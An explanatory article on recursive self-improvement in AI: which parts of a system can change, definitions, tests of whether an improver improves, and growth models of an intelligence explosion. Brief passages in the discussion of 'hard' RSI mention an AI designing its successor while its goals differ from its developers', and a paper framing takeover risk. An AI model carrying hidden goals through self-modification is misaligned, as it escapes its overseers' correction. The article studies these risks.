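# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems, and the proposal to limit self-modification to efficiency

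## The parts of an AI system that can be changed

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the process that produces later improvements. For example, a system might write better training software for its successor, which then does the same for the next one. The term covers cases ranging from programs that edit their own instructions to a hypothetical AI that designs and trains its replacement without human help.

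Until recently, people did nearly all the work of building AI systems. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its early staff writing code and documents on laptops. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, though people still chose most of the goals. Some researchers think that handing the remaining steps to AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress. One response is to let AI systems change themselves only in certain ways. Judging that idea requires knowing what an AI system consists of and which parts can change.

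### How a language model is made and run

A large language model is a long calculation that takes text as input and gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write an answer, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model's weights are the numbers in the calculation that stay the same from one run to the next, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The architecture specifies how many layers the calculation has, how they connect and what each one does with its input. Almost every leading model uses some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

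The weights start random, and training sets them. A training program takes a passage from the training data, runs the model to predict each next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, these shifts produce a model that can continue almost any text. Developers call this pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the weights further using example conversations, people's ratings of answers, and math or programming problems whose solutions software can check. This division into two stages is a simplification. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list the tasks that make up AI research, does not use it because real training is messier and some tasks belong to no single stage.

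The choice of training data greatly affects how well a model performs. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called DataComp for Language Models, in which a fairly small model of 7 billion weights scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It needed 40% less computation than the previous best effort. The project's researchers found that using a model to filter the data was the most important factor in assembling a good training set.

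Training compute is the computation that goes into creating a model. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ for an answer of a thousand tokens. The training run therefore takes as many operations as thirty billion answers, but it happens once, while inference happens every time someone asks a question. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have increased inference compute because they generate many more tokens for each question.

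Inference does not change a model's weights, so the model retains nothing from a task unless something outside it keeps a record. That is one job of the surrounding program, which developers call a harness or scaffold. The harness assembles the model's input, passes it in and reads the output. If the output contains a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the next input. A model that works in such a loop is called an agent. The harness can also save notes and add them to later inputs, which is what "memory" usually means in these systems.

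The harness contributes more in some systems than in others. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that write software and points out that a harness's design shapes what the model can observe and do. Some harnesses coordinate several copies of a model in different roles, or generate many candidate repairs for a bug and pick among them. But Agentless, one of the systems in the survey, gets competitive results with a fixed sequence of steps: find the faulty code, repair it, and check the repair.

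### From prompts to chips

A system could in principle change seven things about itself or its successor, from the shallowest to the deepest: its prompts and tools, the code around the model, the low-level code that runs on the chips, the weights, the training method, the architecture, and the design of the chips. Any change a system makes to its own code, weights, tools or training counts as self-modification, whether or not it is an improvement. Work on other people's software does not count, such as when a coding agent makes a customer's program run faster.

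Zhou and colleagues cover part of this range by writing an agent at step *t* as a triple, A*ₜ* = (S*ₜ*, H*ₜ*, θ*ₜ*), where S stands for reusable resources such as memory, skills and tools, H for the surrounding program and θ for the weights. (They call H the "architecture", a word that below always means the plan of the neural network.) They order the parts by depth because depth affects how widely a lesson applies and how easily it can be undone. A lesson stored as a note affects the agent only when the surrounding program retrieves it, and a person can delete it. The same lesson in the weights can affect almost anything the agent does and is much harder to trace or reverse. A deeper change is not necessarily a better one, because a wrong lesson can be stored in the weights as easily as a right one.

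Prompts and tools are the easiest to change, since a prompt is only text. People write the main instructions today, and agents add their own notes, routines and tools. Live-SWE-agent, one of the systems in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), writes small utilities for itself while fixing a bug. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds a library of skills as short programs and combines them later. A self-evolving agent may have exactly the same components as an ordinary one. The survey distinguishes the two by which components the agent can alter based on its own experience.

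The surrounding code is ordinary software, and at the leading companies AI models now write much of it while engineers direct and review the work. Researchers have also built agents that rewrite their own harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the most thorough version, in which the current agent works on its own code to produce a candidate for the next agent and can change any part of the program. Developers of commercial products are more cautious, and Zhou and colleagues find that they favour notes, tools and harnesses that people can inspect and edit.

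The low-level code beneath the harness tells a chip how to carry out the model's arithmetic, such as how to split up a large multiplication and when to fetch numbers from memory. Specialist engineers write this code, increasingly with the help of AI models. It is hard to place in an order of depth because it is close to the hardware, yet a correct rewrite should leave the model's answers unchanged apart from small rounding differences. Anthropic tests each new model on a closely related skill by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

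Developers change a model's weights by training it further, because no one can read billions of numbers as instructions and edit them by hand as a programmer edits code. Today a company's staff decide when to train and on what, while models supply a growing share of the training data. Yang and colleagues give the example of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text. An existing model rated sample documents for educational value, and researchers used those ratings to train a filter for the rest. Other research systems train a model on its own attempts. WebRL, an agent that operates websites, builds its next training exercises from the tasks it failed.

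The training method includes the mix of data, the way attempts are scored, and the size of each change to the weights. Human researchers choose which methods to try, while AI agents write and run a growing share of the experiments. The work is divided in much the same way for the architecture, where large changes are rare. Anthropic names the transformer as one of a few paradigm-shifting ideas in AI's recent history, and says that such ideas arrive years apart, with much incremental work in between.

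Chip design is the lowest-level part on the list and the slowest to change. Engineers at Nvidia, Google and a few other companies design the chips with software that automates parts of the job, and a factory has to make each new chip before anyone can run a model on it.

These parts also differ in whether a system that changes them affects itself or mostly its successor. An agent with the right permissions could rewrite its prompt, harness or low-level code and be running the new version within minutes. New weights require a training run, which can take months for a large model. A substantially new architecture usually requires a new model, because the old weights no longer fit, and a new chip affects only the systems that later run on it.

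People and AI models do this work together, and their shares of it are changing. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in September 2026. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. Epoch AI describes level 4 of its automation scale in nearly the same way. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

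### Capability, efficiency and effective compute

Capability is the range of tasks a system can perform. Efficiency is the amount of useful output it produces per unit of computation on those tasks. A pocket calculator that performs the same calculations as an older model but runs twice as long on one battery has the same capability and greater efficiency.

Suppose a company's model can produce a million answers a day on its chips, and an engineer rewrites the low-level code so that each answer takes half as much computation. The same chips can now produce two million answers a day. Efficiency has doubled, but capability in the strict sense has not changed, because the answers are no better and the model still cannot answer questions it could not answer before. Effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, has also doubled,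 much as if the company had bought a second set of chips.

Researchers use the term "effective compute" mostly when discussing training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better training software as software that reaches the same capability with less training compute, and effective compute as that efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute spent. If a better way of filtering data halves the compute needed for a given model, the developer can save the difference or use the full amount to train a model that would have needed twice as much compute under the old method. Estimates of progress in training do not include savings in inference, which allow more copies of a model to run at once.

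The efficiency gain from a change often depends on the amount of training compute. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who tests a change only on small models may therefore misjudge its effect on a large one.

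In the example of the answers, it also matters what the company does with the chips it no longer needs for the first million answers. It could use them to serve more customers, train its next model, or run AI agents on research. Outsiders can rarely tell which. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computation and how much of their research is done by AI.

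By these definitions, a rule that lets a system modify itself only to save computation would leave its capability unchanged. Whether the rule would also keep the system from becoming more dangerous depends on how separate efficiency and capability are in working systems.

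## What makes self-improvement recursive

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) separates three levels: self-modification, in which a system changes itself but does not necessarily get better; self-improvement, in which it gets better at its work but not necessarily at improving itself; and recursive self-improvement, in which it also gets better at improving itself.

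At the first level, a program modifies itself but may not perform any better. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their code to evade antivirus software but still do the same job. A program at the second level does improve, but its method of finding improvements stays the same. A genetic algorithm, for instance, randomly varies candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. Yampolskiy expects such programs to make big gains early, then smaller and rarer ones. A program at the third level also gets better at finding improvements, so each new version is better than the original at designing the next. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that had reached this level.

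Yampolskiy counts solving the same problems faster, or with less memory, as an improvement. Buying more memory does not make a system's self-improvement recursive, because the system gets no better at improving itself, but designing a faster kind of memory could. A rule that permitted only savings in computation would therefore still permit self-improvement, and whether it permitted recursion would depend on which programs became more efficient. Halving the computation used by a program that looks for improvements to itself lets it try twice as many with the same resources, while the same saving in a program that sorts photographs only helps with sorting photographs.

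Yampolskiy adds that a truly recursive system's improvements should grow over time instead of showing diminishing returns. This definition is awkward because nobody could call a system recursive until its gains had grown for many rounds. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a simpler criterion, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A process can meet that criterion and still slow down or stop.

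### From seed AI to the present use

Before recursive self-improvement had a name, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the defined concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, who developed it in 2001 and 2007 as part of a theory of "seed AI". His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section on seed AI. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss these ideas, defines it as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It might begin with very little intelligence and pass the human level after many rounds.

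Yudkowsky used "non-recursive optimization" for the case where one component optimises another. In the recursive case, the system's capacity to improve also grows.

The idea of a program editing its source code fits language models poorly, because most of what they can do depends on their weights. The term "recursive self-improvement" has still spread to other uses. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Yudkowsky with popularising it and observes that people now apply it to AI systems that write code without supervision.

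### The learner and the improver

To apply the idea to current systems, researchers separate the part that does the work from the part that makes it better. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, call these the learner, *x*, and the improver, *φ*. In slightly simplified notation, one round of improvement consists of two steps:

*xₜ₊₁* = *U*(*xₜ*, *Dₜ*; *φₜ*)

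*φₜ₊₁* = *R*(*φₜ*, *xₜ*, *Dₜ*)

*D* is the experience available in round *t*. In the first step, *U*, the current improver uses that experience to update the learner. The second step, *R*, revises the improver, which includes the rules for choosing what to practise, judging the results, making updates and accepting them. If the improver stays the same in every round (*φₜ₊₁* = *φₜ*), the system learns by a fixed procedure, however good it becomes. Recursion begins when the first step uses a revised improver to produce the next learner.

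When a robot keeps dropping things, training it on its failed grasps changes *x*. The system also changes *φ* if it detects that its training data contain few examples of objects slipping, changes the rule for selecting practice attempts, and uses the new rule from then on.

The same component can belong to the learner or the improver, depending on its use. A robot's model of the physical world is part of the learner when the robot uses it to plan a movement, and part of the improver when it generates practice data. Similarly, a language model is part of the learner when it answers customers' questions and part of the improver when it writes training code.

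By this standard, most machine learning runs on a fixed procedure. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares several related methods. Reinforcement learning improves behaviour under a reward and an update rule that people chose beforehand. Automated machine learning searches for better architectures and training settings, and some of these searches learn from their own past results, but the rule that trains the search stays the same. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, comes closest. It can produce an update rule that trains other models better than the old one, but the outer procedure that found the rule does not change.

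The second equation leaves open what improves *R*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that adding a higher-level improver for each improver leads to an infinite regress. They instead combine the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into one program that can edit all of itself. *Gödel Agent* (2024) had earlier drawn the same contrast between an agent with a fixed learning algorithm and one that updates the algorithm too. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) express it with an improvement procedure that takes in the whole system, including itself, and returns the next version of everything.

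In practice, something always stays fixed. In the main experiments with hyperagents, the underlying language model, the scoring, and the rule for choosing which earlier version to build on did not change. Han and colleagues accept this. They count a system that rewrites its own reward code and trains on the result as having revised its improvement process, even if the program that writes the code never changes. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that the revised process works better, since a system can make its improver worse by editing it.

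### How to test for a better improver

A series of better and better agents does not prove that the process for improving them also got better. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, notes that all the gains may come from a fixed update strategy. Two kinds of experiment can help to show whether the process itself improved.

The more direct one is a swap test. Researchers give the earlier improver, *φ*₀, and the later one, *φ*₁, the same starting system and the same budget, then measure the resulting systems on tasks that weren't used in the process. Write *g*(*x*, *φ*) for the expected gain when improver *φ* works on learner *x*. The later improver is better for that learner if *g*(*x*, *φ*₁) > *g*(*x*, *φ*₀).

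An ordinary run never measures both sides of that inequality. It measures *g*(*x*₀, *φ*₀), then *g*(*x*₁, *φ*₁), and so on, with the learner and improver changing together. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the problem with two systems that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second, because the second is easier to improve. If a run uses its old improver on the first system and its new improver on the second, gains rise eightfold even though the two improvers are equally good. Gains can also shrink as a system nears the top of its benchmark, even while its improver gets better.

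The other experiment runs the whole process twice, once normally and once with the first improver held fixed while the rest of the system improves. It measures whether letting the improver change helped over the full run. It does not show that the later improver is better than the earlier one on the same system, because the two runs are usually working on different systems after the first few rounds.

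Few researchers have done the swap test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies in which researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving, and 26 of these claimed to have produced a better improver. Only four had compared an earlier and a later improver using the same starting point and budget. The later improver did better in three of those comparisons, and the fourth had mixed results. Another seven studies held the improver fixed in a control run.

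Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, ran one of the four. Their system improves a model by changing its training data, its harness or its weights, and it also revises its own policy for choosing among these. They gave the original improver and the updated improver identical copies of one released system. On equal budgets, the original added 4.9 points and the updated version added 7.2. This is good evidence that the updated improver is better at one starting point, on tasks whose answers software can check, such as coding and closed-form science questions. To support a claim that such gains compound, repeated tests would have to show growing differences.

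AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, produced a less favourable result. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used it to rewrite the code of an agent that itself improves other programs, such as machine-learning scripts. Over eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's score on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. But one human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all of the rewrites, while the agents it rewrote ran on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The run showed that a fixed improver could make a better research agent, but not that a research agent could get better at improving itself.

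The researchers then used one of the discovered agents to do the rewriting. They ran it and the human-built agent three times each, for 50 steps per run, from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because there were so few runs, and more would have cost too much.

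Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of evidence. Their hyperagents learned to predict whether a conference would accept a paper and to design rewards for training a walking robot. The median test scores on these tasks were 0.710 and 0.372, respectively, when the part that makes improvements could itself change, and 0.0 and 0.213 when it was fixed. The zero somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the first agent failed by answering in the wrong format, and some of the gain came from learning the right one.

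They then moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept the improving part fixed. The evolved agents produced much better graders within 50 attempts, while the original agent typically made no progress. Chen and colleagues did not count this as a swap test, because the task-solving part had moved along with the improving part. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* describes a further experiment that separates the two, and it attributes nearly all of the benefit to the improving part.

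Luo and colleagues set a stricter standard with two links. First, the lessons an improver has learned from earlier repairs must help it handle new failures better than a version without those lessons. Second, the improved improver must help produce its own next improvement. To test this, researchers would have the improver revise itself twice from the same records, once with its lessons and once without. The revision made with the lessons must outperform both the other revision and the improver it started from. Luo and colleagues found no robot study that had isolated a gain from either link.

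*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a "recursive gain" as either a comparable further improvement for strictly less work or a greater improvement for the same resources. By the first criterion, a change that only makes the improver more efficient is a recursive gain, even if the improvements the improver finds are no bigger. Limiting self-modification to efficiency would therefore still allow recursion, unless the limit also prevented the system from modifying the improver.

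### "Easy" and "hard" versions

People who agree on the definition can still have different processes in mind. A forum post titled *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes two of them. In "easy" RSI, AI becomes good enough at research and development to replace the human researchers who build AI, and then builds other, better AI systems. In "hard" RSI, a system goes beyond adjusting its weights and makes a new version of itself that has exactly the same memories and goals but needs less computation or data. The post's example, which it describes as completely unrealistic, is a language model that replaces one kind of layer in its own network with another without suffering any damage.

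The post describes the easy version as a direct continuation of what AI companies already do, and suggests that the hard version may be impossible with neural networks. It also argues that a system that trains a successor risks giving it the wrong goals, and that the hard version avoids this danger because a system that modifies itself keeps the goals it had.

That conclusion follows from the definition, which stipulates that the goals survive. The definition gives no method for preserving them or checking that they are intact. A system with harmful goals would preserve those too. One reply mentions such a case from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, where an AI designs the next model when its own goals already differ from those of its developers.

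Other commenters challenge the division itself. One describes a continuum, on which a coding agent that writes most of its own code is an early, partial form of RSI. Another asks how a "new version" differs from a "successor". The author answers that GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be easy RSI, while GPT-5 turning into something else without losing any information would be hard RSI.

Hard RSI resembles efficiency-directed self-modification, in which a system may only reduce the resources it needs for what it already does. The resemblance is closer for computation than for data, because a system that needs less computation can still give the same answers, while one that needs less data learns more from the same experience and will soon know things that the old version would not. A process can fit either label without being recursive in the sense of the two equations. For example, a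 model could make itself more efficient once and then stop, and a team of AI researchers could follow one fixed recipe for every successor.

### What improves, and who checks it

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, replace the single division with a grid. They surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them first by what improves. In 393 papers, a system improves while in use, for example by revising its answers, notes or tools. In 340, it trains on data or rewards it generated. The evaluator, meaning the judge or test used to determine what counts as better, is the subject of 318 papers, and 139 concern systems that do AI research. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

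The grid's other axis is how closed the loop is. In the most open loop, a person reviews every change. In a partly closed loop, tests or an AI judge score changes automatically, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the middle category. The counts measure activity only roughly, because keyword rules did much of the sorting and the total still includes some papers that don't belong.

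The survey mainly distinguishes between bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended RSI, where the system can also change the standard or the machinery of improvement and nothing external constrains it. This use of "recursive" is narrower than the learner and improver equations require. An agent could rewrite its entire method of improvement and still be judged by a test that it can neither see nor change. Under the equations, that would be recursion if the new method worked better, but the fixed test would keep it from being open-ended RSI in the survey's sense. The difference matters for any proposed limit because a fixed evaluator restricts what a recursive process can adopt but does not stop the recursion.

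### What "self" refers to

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. An AI company consists of staff, chips, data, models and ordinary software, and it is unclear which of these is the self that improves. Yampolskiy noticed a version of this problem in 2015. If each generation replaces most of the code, little of the original program remains, so it is hard to call the result the same system. He suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement", which avoids the question of identity but leaves out weights and chips.

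In some recent work, the system that improves itself need not be a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something that AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can do together, without any one program rewriting itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models the whole research system, which can include human researchers.

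The wider boundary describes companies better, but it makes recursion less remarkable. By that standard, the computer industry has been improving itself recursively for decades, because engineers use computers to design better computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore uses a separate term, autonomous recursive self-improvement, for the case where AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction.

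*From Grind to Grasp* tests a system's part in the process by asking whether changing something in the current system would change how the next one is produced. If a company could replace its newest model with an old one and build the same successor with the same effort, the newest model contributed nothing to the loop. Under this test, "self" means whatever part is changed, and anyone who claims recursion has to name that part.

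### Four borderline cases

The first is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a chip and makes them run faster. Yampolskiy imagines one that optimises its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain would be zero, because the compiler's set of optimisations is fixed and it has applied them all. Yampolskiy uses the example to illustrate how ordinary self-improvement runs out. Yet the faster compiler would do well in a swap test on efficiency, because it turns any new program into the same optimised code in less time. The gain is therefore recursive by the criterion of *From Grind to Grasp*, although it shrinks to zero. It is also a pure case of efficiency-directed self-modification, since the compiler's output never changes.

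A model that speeds up the code used to train its successor has not modified itself in the narrow sense, but that code is part of the system the company uses to improve its models, and the next model benefits. Chen and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, as one whose discoveries feed back into AI development. A faster training run is already an improvement to the process, and the loop goes further if the successor is better at making such changes. Anthropic's models became far better at this kind of work within a year, but the company's tests do not measure how much of that progress came from earlier models and how much from extra chips, data and human ideas, so they cannot establish recursion.

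An agent that rewrites its tools while its weights stay frozen is improving recursively if it also uses those tools to make the next rewrite, because the process that produces the improvements then changes too. If the tools only help it with its tasks, it is learning under a fixed procedure. Yang and Xu tried both with a simulated robot arm controlled by a language model that never changed. At first the system could rewrite only the rules and facts that the model read. Later it could also rewrite the method for writing them. With the rewritten rules and facts, the robot passed between 18 and 42 more of 99 unfamiliar test episodes than it did with the starting text.

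Most of that gain came from using fewer requests to the language model. Each episode allowed the robot a fixed number of requests, and with the new text it needed 14 to 26% fewer for the same work, so it could finish tasks on which it had previously run out. The evidence that the system had improved its method of improvement was weaker. It adopted one rewrite of that method, whose results looked better, but three runs with each method were too few to establish that the new one was better.

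The last case is a laboratory where AI writes most of the code and people choose the direction. Yampolskiy calls this arrangement indirect recursive improvement, as opposed to direct RSI, where the system makes all the changes itself. The people's choices are part of the improvement process and may be the hardest part to replace. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished human papers. The agents could write the experimental code but persisted with approaches that were plainly failing.

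Whether such a laboratory is recursive depends on how its models affect its research, and the share of code they write is a poor measure of that. A company could test the effect by giving one team an older model and a matched team a newer one, with the same chips and the same number of months, and comparing the models they build. This would be enormously expensive. Weco AI could not afford enough runs even to compare two agents that were rewriting a few files of code.

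## Why recursion might accelerate AI progress

A recursive process can still slow down, as the compiler that optimises itself does after a few passes. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that AI progress would speed up instead. The argument has three premises:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. People could build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
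3. A better designer designs a better machine, which is then a better designer still.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote this usually leave out the condition at the end, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also assumed that the machine would work on its successors, whether by choice or on instruction.

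The three premises can all be true without an explosion. Suppose every machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half as large as the one before. The improvements never stop, but their total never exceeds twice the first. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that returns do not diminish too fast. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed one version, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that any increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

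### Returns on cognitive investment

The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how much extra thinking a machine gets in return when it uses its thinking to improve its software or build faster computers. Yudkowsky compares this to a pile of uranium, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each one, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1.

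One argument for a "fizzle", with *k* below 1, is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, so *w* units of work return only log(*w*). In base 10, 1,000 units of work return 3 units, and reinvesting those 3 raises the return to just 3.001. The argument for steady growth, with *k* slightly above 1, is that the world economy is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, yet it has grown roughly exponentially for decades without exploding.

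Yudkowsky leans towards a third view, that *k* could be far above 1. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent. Evolution also did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to reach *Homo erectus*. He calls this evolutionary argument incredibly oversimplified, and asks researchers to write down explicit curves for the returns so that the curves can be tested against evidence.

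### A growth model with one main number

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a future in which AI does all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress could then come only from software. They ask whether that progress would keep accelerating, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion.

They begin with a deliberately simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computation that such a researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next halving takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second halving takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half,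 and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each halving takes more than twice as many papers as the one before.

The AI researchers in this example never get smarter. The chips just run more of them, so the explosion comes entirely from efficiency. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, similarly separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Eth and Davidson's full model also includes capability gains, measured in the same unit as efficiency gains. A capability gain counts as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead gives efficiency and capability separate roles.

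The number of copies could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On tests of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of work, so the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as current ones.

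The condition for acceleration takes a few lines of algebra. Let *A* be the level of software and *Q* the total research done so far, both set to 1 at the start. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles when *Q* doubles once:

*A* = *Q*^*r*

Once AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, and so to *A*. If *c* is the research that one unit of software produces in a month, then

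d*Q*/d*t* = *cA*

By the first equation, the percentage growth of *A* is *r* times the percentage growth of *Q*, which is *cA*/*Q*. Replacing *Q* with *A*^(1/*r*) gives the growth rate of software:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *rcA*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive, so software grows faster as it gets better. If *r* is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/*r*), and therefore multiplies the time to the next doubling by 2^(1/*r* − 1). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

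| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| *r* = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| *r* = 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

After three years, software is about 64 times better at *r* = 2, 8 times better at *r* = 1 and 4 times better at *r* = 0.5. These figures assume no duplication of effort, so that ten researchers achieve as much in a month as one does in ten months. With duplication, the three figures would be closer together.

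At *r* = 2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives limits on growth from a data centre's power supply, cooling, memory and bandwidth. The model can still describe the period before such limits take effect, which could include a great deal of progress.

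A process that slows down can be fast at first. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

### Ideas get harder to find

The usual objection to the idea that recursion would accelerate progress is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, leaving harder ones for later. Chan and colleagues cite evidence from computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping progress steady has required many more researchers over time.

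The growth model already allows for this. Even at *r* = 2, each doubling of software takes 41% more research than the one before, but the AI workforce doubles in the meantime, so progress still speeds up. At *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so progress slows even though the workforce has doubled. The objection holds only if *r* is below 1.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from Epoch AI, which had compared growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in the number of people publishing on them. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to modern AI, and its range was 0.8 to 2.4. Chan and colleagues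 cite later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The ranges around two of these estimates extend below 1, so the evidence favours acceleration but doesn't establish it.

To see how fast progress could become, Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) *E*^*λ*

*E* is the amount of research labour, *λ* measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this version, *r* = *λ*/*β*. The average estimates are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, and progress that would take a year at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

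The *λ* estimate of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, but some duplication of effort should keep the multiplier below 2. With *λ* = 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The estimate may be high because researchers had far more computation each year, and the calculation attributes to them the progress that the extra chips made possible. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make estimates of *r* too high. Most estimates also leave out post-training and better harnesses, which could make them too low.

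Eventually *r* must fall, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best. Eth and Davidson think this limit is probably far away. They estimate that a human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations from birth to about age 30, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 100 times as many. If the brain estimate is about right, matching human learning efficiency would by itself save a lot of computation.

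### Experiments need chips

Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity leaves out the need for experiments. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of researchers grows while the supply of chips does not.

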